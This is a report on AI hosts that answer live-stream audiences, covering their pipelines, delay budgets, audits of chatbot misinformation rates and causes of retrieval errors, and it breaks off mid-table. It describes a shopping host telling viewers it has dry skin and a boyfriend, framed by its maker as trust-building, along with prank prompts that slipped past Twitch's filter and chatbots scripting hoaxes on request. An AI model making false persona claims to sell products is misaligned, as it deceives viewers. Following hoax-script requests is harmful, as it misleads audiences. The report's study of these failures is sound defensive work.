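# Misinformation from AI hosts that answer live audiences, and how to check facts before they speak

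## How a live host turns a viewer's question into speech

A live host is a chatbot that answers an audience's questions aloud during a broadcast or stream. Viewers type into the chat beside the video. Software picks a message, writes a reply and speaks it in a synthetic voice, usually while an animated figure moves its lips. A candidate for governor has used a live host to answer voters, and a start-up uses one to advertise its software. The most famous live host is Neuro-sama, a cartoon entertainer on the streaming sites Twitch and YouTube that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers* (2025) reported that it had 845,000 followers on Twitch and 753,000 on YouTube.

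Like other chatbots, live hosts sometimes say things that are false or out of date. A fact-checker has to catch these errors while the answer is still text, before the audience hears it. The system's design determines how much time there is for this check and whether the complete answer is ever available during it.

### Two hosts that went on air

Takahiro Anno, a 33-year-old software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 without party backing and came fifth out of 56 candidates (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *Rewiring Democracy Now*). His campaign included a "24-Hour AI Town Meeting", as *Takahiro Yasuno to run for Governor of Tokyo*, a machine translation that misreads his surname, calls it. Viewers posted questions in the comments of a YouTube Live stream, and AI Anno, an avatar of the candidate, answered them around the clock, according to *Technical Notes on "AI Anno" in the Tokyo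 Gubernatorial Election*, written during the campaign by an outside developer of similar characters. People could also phone the avatar.

Accounts differ on how many questions AI Anno answered. *The Birth Story of AI Anno* summarises a video in which three of the developers gave a total of about 7,400 in 16 days. Schneier and Sanders give 8,600 over a continuous 17-day stream. The totals differ by 1,200, but an extra day at the average rate would add fewer than 500 questions, so unless the last day was unusually busy, the two totals probably count slightly different things. On either count, AI Anno answered a question roughly every three minutes, day and night, for more than two weeks.

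The developers describe four stages: searching for relevant knowledge, filtering, writing the answer, and checking for hallucinations, which are statements the model has made up. The system used OpenAI's GPT-4 language model to process language and Microsoft's Azure cloud for the server and the voice. The team's Japanese blog posts are the fullest documentation, and Nishio's *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election* lists them for foreign readers. One post covers how AI Anno generated its responses, another covers how the team used human input to improve them, and a third is a "full postmortem" of what went wrong.

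*Ottilie* (Chen, 2026), which came two years later, describes a host that was trained and tested on Chinese skincare broadcasts and now runs unattended on an English-language Twitch channel. There it promotes a conversational AI product made by ModelsLive, the company behind the host. Chen founded ModelsLive, so the paper is a maker's account of its own product. It is still unusually useful because it reports how long every stage took in the laboratory and the much longer times on air.

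### From the chat to a draft

One test question for Ottilie came from a viewer with dry skin in winter who wanted a face cream. This section follows that question through the system as an example.

The host first has to pick a question, because a stream has one voice and may have hundreds of people typing, whereas a text chatbot can answer everyone in separate windows. On Twitch, Ottilie gives each viewer at most one reply every 30 seconds and keeps no more than three messages waiting, newest first. Chen introduced these limits so that a few accounts flooding the chat could not hold up everyone else, but they also leave some questions unanswered.

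Next, a classifier sorts the message into one of four intents: inquiry, scepticism, appreciation or antagonism. The face cream question is an inquiry, which calls for product guidance. A hostile message would call for a joke.

The host next searches for relevant information. A language model on its own writes from patterns it absorbed in training. If a viewer asks about a cream that went on sale last month, the model will probably still produce a fluent sentence about it, even if its training data didn't cover the cream. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the technique central to this report, means fetching relevant passages first and then having the model write an answer from them. The host fetches these passages from a searchable store of documents called the retrieval index. Software then pastes them into the model's instructions beside the question, without changing the model itself.

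Ottilie's skincare index held only 12 product records and a glossary of 23 ingredients. Each record listed the product's ingredients, texture, suitable skin types, directions and a disclaimer. The search matched words in the viewer's comment against product categories and scored how well each record covered them. It took 38 milliseconds.

Larger collections usually need more than a search for shared words. A common method turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for fees can then find a passage that mentions only tuition. *Hi-Reco* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a talking avatar that uses this method to answer questions from a university's customer service documents. Searching the whole collection took 6.0 seconds. When a classifier first sent each question to one of five smaller indexes (academics,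 finance, campus services, IT, library), the search took 3.9 seconds, but the relevance score of the best passage fell from 4.86 to 4.01. Huang and colleagues call this impact minimal, though a stricter reader might disagree. Even the faster search was about a hundred times slower than Ottilie's. Retrieval can be a negligible part of the total delay or one of the largest, depending on what is in the index and how the software searches it.

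AI Anno also looked up information. Schneier and Sanders describe the avatar as trained on Anno's manifesto, but its first stage was a knowledge search, which suggests that the software fetched policy text for each question and did not rely on the model having learned it. The filtering stage presumably discarded search results that were irrelevant to the question.

The distinction matters in practice because a campaign can update an index in minutes but cannot retrain a model that fast. Anno invited the public to propose changes to his platform and accepted 87, including one on public funding of a vaccine for pregnant women that he accepted after a single day. An answer drawn from the previous day's copy of the platform would have been stale, meaning correct when written but no longer so.

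Once the passages are in place, the model writes a draft. A draft is an answer, or one sentence of an answer, that nobody has heard yet. For the viewer with dry skin, Ottilie's draft recommended Cloud Cream, described it as fairly rich and good for the skin barrier, and added "I have dry, sensitive skin myself" and a story about a boyfriend who bought the jar.

A claim is one statement in a draft that can be true or false by itself, and this draft contains several. The claims about texture and the skin barrier are grounded if the retrieved product record supports them. The claim about dry skin cannot be true, and no record could support it, because Ottilie has no skin. Chen presents the anecdote as a strength, a way to build trust.

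A grounded answer can still be false. If the product record contains a mistake, or a manifesto relies on a bad statistic, the host will repeat the error. Sometimes the search finds nothing useful. The designer then has to choose between letting the model answer from its training and having the host abstain, which means declining to answer or admitting that it does not know.

AI Anno's fourth stage put a checker, a program or model that assesses whether evidence supports a claim, between the draft and the voice. A checker can let a false claim through (a miss) or stop a sound one (a false alarm). The developers say that detecting hallucinations is a focus of their work, but their description gives no rate for either kind of error.

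Ottilie has no such stage in the laboratory design. The model writes six candidate answers, and a scoring function marks down any that drift to the wrong product, mention products they should not, or repeat earlier replies. The answer with the highest score is selected. This mostly filters for relevance and style, so if all six candidates contain the same falsehood, the selected answer will contain it too.

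### From the draft to sound

Text-to-speech software turns the draft into audio, and the delay depends heavily on how the software receives the text. Huang and colleagues gave their voice system the same answer in two ways. When they sent the whole text at once, the first sound came after 10.2 seconds. When they split it into phrases and began playing the first while the software processed the rest, the wait fell to 1.5 seconds.

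Live systems can start speaking even earlier, before the model has finished writing. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a team at Salesforce who built a voice agent for a hospital reception desk as a tutorial, do this with a small piece of code called a sentence buffer. The language model produces text a fragment at a time, and the buffer collects the fragments until it meets a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space. It ignores the dots in "Dr." and in decimal numbers, and holds back anything under ten characters. It sends each finished sentence to the voice while the model writes the next.

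In a round-number example, Qiu and colleagues show what the overlap saves. If recognising the caller's speech takes 400 milliseconds, writing the full reply 800 and synthesising it 400, a system that does these one after another needs 1,600 milliseconds before it makes a sound. A streaming system only has to wait for the first sentence (300) and the first scrap of audio (200):

400 + 300 + 200 = 900 milliseconds

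The host starts speaking before its full answer has been generated, which makes false answers harder to catch. While the audience hears the first sentence, the third has not been written. A checker can therefore examine each sentence once it is complete, but it cannot review the whole answer before speech begins. If the third sentence contradicts the first, the audience will already have heard the first.

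In the last step, Ottilie's software combines the animated figure, the captions and the chat box into one picture, adds the sound, compresses the result and sends it to Twitch, which relays it to viewers. An early version released each caption when the speech was synthesized rather than when it was played, so captions ran more than ten seconds ahead of the voice. Chen fixed this as a matter of polish, but the timing also matters for accuracy. A caption publishes the answer just as the voice does, so a check that runs after the caption appears is too late.

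### The delay budget

Time to first audio is the delay from the end of a viewer's question to the first sound of the answer. The delay budget is the longest time to first audio that the format can bear, divided among the stages of the system. Chen timed Ottilie's stages on an A100, a fast data-centre processor:

| Stage | Time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the viewer's intent | 12 ms | 1% |
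| Searching the index | 38 ms | 2% |
| Writing six candidate answers | 1,240 ms | 78% |
| Ranking the candidates | 85 ms | 5% |
| Synthesising the first sentence | 210 ms | 13% |
| Total to first audio | 1,585 ms | |

Chen puts the limit for a live stream at about two seconds. These figures leave 415 milliseconds, so any added fact checker would have to finish in that time or take time from writing the answer.

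The figures did not hold on the real Twitch channel, where the host runs on a single rented machine with a cheaper processor, an A10G, and a compressed version of the model that just fits in its memory. The first sentence of a reply is ready after 8.2 to 8.8 seconds, and a viewer waits about 10 seconds from sending a message to hearing the answer, down from about 40 seconds in the first test broadcast. The company achieved most of this improvement by switching the channel to Twitch's low-latency mode, having the host speak each sentence as soon as it was complete, and capping replies at 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The cap alone cut the wait for the first sentence from 15.9 seconds to 8.2.

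Chen does not report whether the system still generates and ranks six candidate answers on the cheaper machine. It probably could not do so in its original form, because ranking needs finished answers and the live system starts speaking before it has one. If the ranking was dropped, the laboratory scores for Ottilie's answers were measured on a somewhat different host from the one on the air. A buyer shown quality and speed figures for a product should ask whether both come from the same configuration.

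Researchers also start timing at different points. The 1.5 seconds that Huang and colleagues report appears to start after the answer is written, so a viewer would also wait for the 3.9-second search and the drafting. The best-known figure from Qiu and colleagues is 755 milliseconds to first audio. This is the sum of 296 milliseconds for the model's first fragment of text, 143 to complete a sentence and 316 for the voice. It excludes recognising what the caller said, which typically took 337 milliseconds or more in their tests. The omission doesn't matter for a live host, because its viewers type, but it does on a phone line.

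### How long people will wait

People talking to each other usually leave a gap of around a fifth of a second between turns. No system described here comes close to that, and telephone voice agents aim for a longer gap. Qiu and colleagues count an agent as real-time if its first audio arrives in under one second. Their agent also waits for 700 milliseconds of silence before it concludes that the caller has finished speaking. With the 755 milliseconds added, the caller hears nothing for about a second and a half, plus any time for speech recognition. One second is a sensible engineering target, but nobody in that project tested when callers lose patience.

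The evidence for streams is even thinner. Chen gives no measurement to support the two-second ceiling, and then describes a public channel that takes ten seconds to reply. Chen considers this delay acceptable because the host keeps narrating while the model works, then reads the viewer's message aloud as the reply arrives, so the audience never hears silence. But the paper has no data on how many viewers stayed, or on whether the person who asked was still listening ten seconds later. It shows only that a company was willing to run a stream with a ten-second delay and thought a forty-second delay was worth fixing.

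Stream viewers are probably more patient than phone callers. A viewer who types a question has a show to watch while waiting, whereas a caller hears only silence. Most of the audience did not ask anything and may not know that a reply is due. The streaming site also adds a lag, so nobody expects an instant response. AI Anno served both viewers and callers from one system, and its developers made the wait feel shorter by having it interject while it generated a reply.

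A builder can reasonably plan on having several seconds to answer on a stream where the host keeps talking, and one or two on a phone line. The extra time makes it possible to consider checks that would be too slow for a telephone agent. The upper limit could be ten, fifteen or twenty seconds, and it seems each channel will have to find it with its own audience.

### What separates a live host from a text chatbot

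The underlying model may be identical. The circumstances in which it makes a mistake are not.

A live host gives a wrong answer to everyone watching, whereas a text chatbot gives it to one person, who can query it, look it up or ignore it. This contrast is central to *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, Hu and Freeman's (2026) study of Neuro-sama. The study cites an incident from early 2023, when the character had nearly 100,000 followers and thousands of people watching at once, and made remarks on air that included scepticism about the Holocaust. Twitch temporarily banned the channel for "hateful conduct", but Holocaust denial is also a false statement of fact, and viewers heard it without delay.

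The audience seldom sees where an answer came from. A text chatbot can print a link beside a sentence for careful readers to follow, but speech has no natural place for a footnote. The screen has room for one, though designers tend to use the space for other things. Ottilie's screen shows the animated host, the captions, the chat, banners for new followers and a panel for the product on sale. Nothing on it helps a viewer tell a grounded claim from an invented one.

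The operator of a text chatbot can delete or replace a message, but a live host can only stop speaking. Ottilie's software can fade out a sentence in 150 milliseconds so that a reply to a viewer can interrupt the sales talk. The same mechanism could cut off a sentence that a slow checker had just flagged, but the audience would already have heard the words before the cut.

Stopping an AI host in time is hard even with a person present. Neuro-sama's creator often appears on stream beside the character, yet Hu and Freeman found that 14% of the 1,891 viewer comments they analysed dealt with the difficulty of controlling its behaviour, either in the moment or by improving it beforehand. These are the impressions of keen fans on a fan channel, many of whom enjoy the chaos, so the figure does not measure how often things go wrong. It does suggest that the developer's presence alone is a weak safeguard.

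Finally, strangers choose the questions, and some of them want the host to fail in public. On Ottilie's first night, several accounts sent strings that look meaningless in writing but sound obscene when a synthetic voice reads them aloud. Chen later ran three of them through Twitch's moderation filter at its strictest setting, and it caught none, because it judges a message by its written meaning. The company therefore built two filters of its own. The first drops unsafe messages before they reach the model, and the second checks everything the audience might hear, including viewers' names and the chat messages the host reads aloud. The filters needed careful tuning, because matching one three-letter term anywhere in a message also removed innocent messages that contained the word "join".

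Both gates screen for obscenity, slurs and attempts to elicit them, so they don't catch a polite question with a false premise, such as why a cream was withdrawn from sale when it never was.

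## How often chatbots that speak or search state falsehoods

The closest evidence on how often a live host would be wrong comes from audits of public chatbots and voice assistants. The auditors asked each product one question at a time, with no audience, and graded the answers. The failure rates they found range from 0% to 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they asked and what they counted as a failure, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing both.

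### Voice assistants asked to repeat a hoax

The audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks online falsehoods, was the most like a broadcast because the products answered aloud. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ on 20 false claims, five each about health, US politics, global news and foreign disinformation. They presented each claim to each product in three ways: a neutral question about whether it was true, a leading question about how or why it had happened, and a hostile request for a script, such as a radio segment, that narrated it as fact. An answer failed if it repeated the falsehood with authority. Refusals did not count as failures.

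| Type of prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0 of 20 |
| Leading question | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0 of 20 |
| Request for a script | 10 of 20 (50%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0 of 20 |
| All prompts | 13 of 60 (22%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | 0 of 60 |

The table above follows NewsGuard's chart, as described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. The opening sentence of NewsGuard's article swaps the script figures, giving 45% for ChatGPT and 50% for Gemini. Only the chart's figures add up to the totals NewsGuard reports (1 + 2 + 10 = 13 for ChatGPT and 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 for Gemini).

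The neutral row is the best guide to how often a chatbot would fail a sincere viewer. But with only one failure in 20, the true rate for such questions could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%.

The script requests matter more for a live host than for a home assistant. Someone who asks for a fake bulletin at home knows that it is fake, but on a stream one viewer types the request and everyone else hears the result. NewsGuard asked ChatGPT Voice to promote a false claim that France was preparing for war. It opened one segment with "Good evening, listeners!" and described a leaked document that supposedly showed France promoting more than 200 officers. A viewer who joined a stream halfway through such a segment would not know that someone had requested it.

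Results also varied by subject. Gemini Live repeated foreign disinformation in 6 of 15 prompts and ChatGPT Voice in 5 of 15, but on health, Gemini Live repeated one false claim and ChatGPT Voice repeated none. When NewsGuard asked for a segment on the dangers of the hepatitis B vaccine, ChatGPT Voice debunked the claim instead. Vaccine myths are old and well documented, which may be why the products handle them better than a hoax that is a few weeks old.

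NewsGuard credits Alexa+'s clean record to its access to accurate news. It bases this on an email from an Amazon vice president, Leila Rouhi, who listed partnerships with the Associated Press, Reuters, several national titles and more than 200 local newspapers. Rouhi also mentioned guardrails and continual testing. Nobody tested Alexa+ without its news partners, so the audit can't separate these causes. Blachez and colleagues concede that the companies disclose too little to explain the differences. Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false, but the article doesn't report how often it did this and how often it declined to answer. Because every claim in the test was false, a host that refused every question would have scored just as well, and the audit doesn't measure how many sound questions Alexa+ would have refused.

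In NewsGuard's text audit of August 2025, ChatGPT repeated false claims in 40% of cases and Gemini in about 17%, according to The Decoder. ChatGPT's rate was lower in the voice audit, and Gemini's was higher. These differences can't reliably show whether chatbots do worse aloud than in writing, because the audits were six months apart and the products had changed in between.

### False premises and quick summaries

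In July 2026, two of the same NewsGuard researchers worked with the US broadcaster NPR on a gentler test of text products, published as *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. They wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. They put all 30 questions to each of six chatbots with web access and did not ask for scripts.

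NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or its sourcing accurately and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

The AI summaries that search engines show above their results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked the false narratives most of the time, Microsoft Bing's failed to do so most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also compared both kinds of AI answer with ordinary search results, counting a results page as a failure if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots left false narratives unchallenged least often, followed by ordinary results pages and then the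 AI summaries.

NPR does not establish why the summaries did worse. A live host may well resemble them more than a chatbot, since it also has to turn a quick search into a short answer. If haste partly explains the gap, the three-quarters figure overstates how well a host limited to a two-second delay would do.

One of the failures would have been worse on air. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The reply didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that no official source confirmed the story. Ottilie's replies stop at 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, so a host with that limit could state the falsehood and be cut off before the caveat.

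Google objected that such queries are rare, which is a fair point and applies to most of these audits. It also said that many of the failed responses gave users context and links, but these are little help to someone listening to a spoken answer.

### News that is still changing

Since February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact have put a neutral question to several models about each claim they are checking. They do this just before publishing their own article, so a model that searches the web cannot yet find Full Fact's correction. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the error rate cannot be calculated from this count.

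Its list still shows what kinds of errors the models made. They made 33 of the listed errors before publication and six afterwards, and one entry can cover up to four models. Of the first 33, 27 concerned pictures or video, such as a fake photograph of a broken Ryanair window. A host that only reads typed messages will seldom have to check whether a photograph is real.

The errors about events are closer to what a live host would face. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but falsely added that the King had intervened in the city's affairs. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok left out the quotation but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor. Both models answered the viewer's question correctly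 at some point but got wrong a detail nobody had asked about.

Google complained that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, unlike most people, and said that its consumer website debunked the same claims. This is a good objection for ordinary users, but testing through a developer channel makes the results more relevant to people building live hosts, who will often use models that way, perhaps without the search and filtering that the consumer product adds.

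*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers to news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists graded 2,709 answers. Significant sourcing problems, including missing citations and citations that did not support the text, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%.

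The 20% figure is more relevant to a live host, which rarely cites anything aloud. Sourcing matters if the host says "according to the BBC", as a broadcaster's host probably would. The study comes close to that case because each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. When Radio France asked about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France segment as fact. Restricting the search to the station's archive would not have prevented this, since the segment was in the archive.

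Results also varied by question. Sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and disputed opinions. A correct death toll can be out of date within hours, and a live news broadcast will attract these kinds of questions.

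The BBC had run an earlier round by itself, and the share of its own answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the later one. No one seems to have repeated the study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures in July 2026. The products those figures cover are now about eighteen months old.

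### Ordinary questions about voting

The audits of voting information come closest to what a campaign's host would hear, because many of the questions are practical and sincere. The US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the largest of them before the November 2026 midterm elections. The researchers took the wording of their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers from seven products across 63 close races. The nonprofit's founder published the results in October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

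In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated a fact that was inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a step. Across questions of all kinds, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. On voting, Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

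Gardner does not give the size of the October sample, so the figures for individual products are hard to weigh. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings when NPR reported them alongside its own test. Bot Mutiny also describes an error that an AI host could make on a candidate's stream. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late.

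States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes two rounds of tests in which researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search routine voter questions. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no factual errors in 402 responses.

Part of the improvement may be real, but the second round covered three states instead of six, and Google changed its product halfway through. From about 2 February, it began replacing written summaries of election topics with a bare list of links, which makes no claims that could be false. The error rate also didn't count omissions. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. A host that did this aloud on a rival's channel would still face a complaint, even though it had said nothing false.

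Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on a range of news topics, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports the results for elections. Nearly 36% of the answers contained at least one factual error, while 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure is not a rate of falsehood, because it includes answers that failed only on bias or choice of sources.

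### Why the rates disagree

How the studies chose their questions explains much of the difference in their results. NewsGuard and Full Fact start from falsehoods that are already circulating, which are the claims most likely to cause a model to make errors, so their tests show how a product handles difficult cases. Gardner's researchers started from what people type into Google, which gives a closer estimate of how often an ordinary user meets an error.

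Even within a single audit, the failure rate depends on how hostile the prompts are. In the voice results, ChatGPT failed on 5% of neutral questions and 50% of requests for scripts about the same 20 claims. Its overall rate of 22% is an average across three equal groups of prompts. If 90% of a stream's viewers asked neutral questions and 10% asked for scripts, ChatGPT would fail on 9.5% of prompts (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%). The rate would be higher on a stream that attracts pranksters.

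Auditors also count different units. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine individual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the cited sources. States United cite a study commissioned by the *New York Times* that puts the share of unsupported answers at 37% to 56%, depending on the model. These sound incompatible, but an answer contains several claims. If each of *n* claims independently has a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, the chance that an answer contains at least one such claim is

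1 − (8/9)ⁿ

An answer with four claims would then contain an unsupported one 38% of the time, and an answer with seven would 56% of the time. Real claims are not independent and the two studies used different questions, so this only shows that their figures can be reconciled. Unsupported is also not the same as false, and most of the unsupported claims in the first study had no citation. The arithmetic still favours short answers, since at the same rate per claim an answer with two claims would contain an unsupported one 21% of the time.

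Changes in how often chatbots refuse to answer make their error rates hard to compare over time. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports that in NewsGuard's text audits, chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to 0%. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts, so about 26% of their answers repeated false claims (18 ÷ 69). If the refused prompts were no harder than the rest, the drop in refusals explains roughly half of the increase. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also points to web access, which made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts and exposed them to new falsehoods on others.

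Results also vary by language. In Gardner's study, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An audit in English is therefore weak evidence of how a host will perform in Spanish or Japanese.

### What a builder can carry over

These percentages do not apply directly to live hosts. A host with a narrow subject and a small, well-maintained index could easily be more accurate than a general chatbot that searches the whole web. It could also be less accurate, because it may run a smaller model, has less time to answer, and faces strangers who compete to embarrass it.

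These patterns are more likely than the exact rates to apply to live hosts. Chatbots state a falsehood far more often when asked to perform it than when asked about it, so a host that takes requests needs a defence against such prompts even if it answers sincere questions well. Facts that change over time are riskier than stable ones. A model can also answer a question correctly and then add something false.

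Even a low error rate produces many errors over a long broadcast. At the 5.1% rate of clear errors in Gardner's study, a host that answered about 7,400 questions in 16 days, as AI Anno did, would give about 377 wrong answers, or about one an hour. AI Anno's own rate may have been quite different, since it had a store of policy documents and a checking stage. But a builder who hears that a chatbot is "95% accurate" should multiply its error rate by the number of questions it will answer.

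### Whether the audience would notice

How much damage those answers do depends on whether people believe them, and surveys suggest that many would. BBC research cited by EBU found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they follow the links, even though checking takes one click.

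Neither figure compares speech with writing, and NewsGuard did not measure how listeners reacted to its voice recordings. These sources therefore don't show whether a voice makes a false answer more believable, or whether a cartoon host makes it less believable. Viewers may check spoken answers less because they have no link to click. A viewer who doubts a sentence has to remember it, open another window and search while the host carries on talking.

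## How a false or outdated claim gets into an answer

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton in which chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate 92% to 95% of the time. The errors could have come from an old web page, a failed search or a model that mixed up two states. Each cause needs a different fix, and the error rate doesn't show which one was responsible.

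To trace an error, an operator needs a log of the question as the software received it, the passages the search returned, the draft and the audio. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system from parts common in industry and sorted its mistakes into 16 types. Several types often occurred together because an early error led to later ones, so it helps to start from the beginning of the pipeline.

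### A misheard question or a false premise

Mishearing affects only hosts that take spoken questions, as AI Anno did by phone. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, and every later stage works from that text. An error in a small word rarely matters, but an error in a name can lead the host to retrieve the wrong records and give a well-supported answer about the wrong person or product.

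Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Speech*, measured how much a news article changes when one program reads it aloud and another transcribes it. The transcripts got 7% of words wrong in English, 9% in Russian and 34% in Kazakh. Names were a particular problem in Kazakh, where the city of Oskemen came out as "Askemin". Some errors came from the synthetic voice, and no human caller took part, so the rates are only a rough guide to errors on a phone line. The gap between languages is probably a better guide, so a builder working in a language with few training recordings can expect more misheard names.

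Typed questions avoid this problem, but they can still contain a false assumption. Leung and colleagues asked their system two questions that it should have abstained from answering. The first was how CleanCo, a housekeeping company, safeguarded its assets and ensured accurate accounts. The system answered that CleanCo did this through its "risk management framework", but the documents described no such safeguard, only plans to deal with competition and economic uncertainty. The second was which stock exchange listed a company called Retail Emporium. The system named the New York Stock Exchange because some irrelevant passages mentioned New York.

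Leung and colleagues blame the irrelevant text in the passages. The wording of the two questions probably contributed too, since both assumed something the documents did not establish. NewsGuard's voice audit also suggests that wording matters, since Gemini Live failed more often on leading questions than on neutral ones.

An operator can recognise a misheard question by comparing the recording with the logged text, especially where callers repeat themselves. The sign of a false premise is a claim in the draft that appears in the viewer's question but in none of the passages.

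### A gap in the index

When the search finds nothing useful, a model can still write a fluent answer from its training. The most direct measurement of this effect comes from Ottilie, the shopping host. Three annotators passed a response only if it made no factual claims from outside the product catalogue. 86% of Ottilie's responses passed when its instructions included the product records, compared with 43% when Chen withheld them.

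These figures measure whether the catalogue supports a claim, so a true remark about a common ingredient fails if the catalogue doesn't contain it. They still show how heavily the host depends on retrieval. Even with the records, about one response in seven contained an unsupported claim. The pass rate fell to 77% when Chen removed the ranking step, which the Twitch version may lack.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in answers a model draws from its training data. The model may name someone who held a post when the data was collected but has since left, or someone who never held it. The outdated name is harder to catch because many old news articles support it.

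Leung and colleagues found that a model can also give a definite answer when its sources lack the information. They asked how much the company Green Fields had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing. When asked for another company's total liabilities, which the documents did not give, it started from $150 million, added and subtracted four other amounts, and answered $85 million. Someone reading that answer could see the odd calculation, but a spoken summary would probably give only the result.

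Sometimes the index holds the answer and the search misses it. In the same study, one question was why the Philippines has so many typhoons. The passage with the explanation called the Philippines only "the country", so the search ranked it too low, and the system gave a vague answer about location, climate and topography.

Partial information is especially hard to handle. *CLADE* (2026) examines how a passage that identifies only the broad family a thing belongs to can lead a model to guess when it would otherwise abstain. For example, a skincare record might state that a range suits sensitive skin without mentioning the cream a viewer asked about. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) looks at questions that the documents cover only in part, where the model should answer what they cover and abstain on the rest. This often happens when viewers ask about price and ingredients in one message.

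The obvious defence is to tell the model to answer only from the passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows that this can work. Given that instruction and three true but irrelevant passages, a model abstained in all 147 runs. With neither the instruction nor any passages, it answered 84% of the questions correctly. But the instruction can also prevent correct answers. With ordinary search results, accuracy was about six points lower than with no search. The model could name Colin Kaepernick's football team unaided, but replied "Not enough information" when the search had missed the relevant passage.

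For a live host, it is usually worth accepting some unnecessary "I don't know" answers to avoid false statements, which do more harm. In the logs, a draft that fills a gap in the retrieved passages will contain a name, date or figure that appears in none of them, and the search scores will often be low.

### An outdated passage

An old document can look as relevant as its replacement. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". The two versions are otherwise the same, so their vectors are nearly identical and a search by meaning can't distinguish the current version from the old one.

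Sorting by publication date only partly solves this. As *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out, a document from 2023 may describe events from 2020, while one from 2018 may state a fact that stayed true until 2022. *TimelyRAG* (2026) covers amended documents whose versions differ mainly in when they take effect or what they apply to. Anno's platform, with its 87 accepted changes, would have been such a document.

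In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, then wrote more than 96,000 test questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. On a sample of 10,000 questions, an ordinary search engine put an outdated document in its top five results 88% of the time and a current one 87% of the time. Favouring newer documents cut the outdated figure to about 50%, but also cut the current figure to 70%.

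The researchers then tested how models used the passages. They gave the models the current date and each document's date, and told them to prefer the latest information. In the comparison below, every model received one current passage and two irrelevant ones, with or without an outdated passage. The remaining answers expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | False, no outdated passage | False, one outdated passage |
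|---|---|---|---|---|
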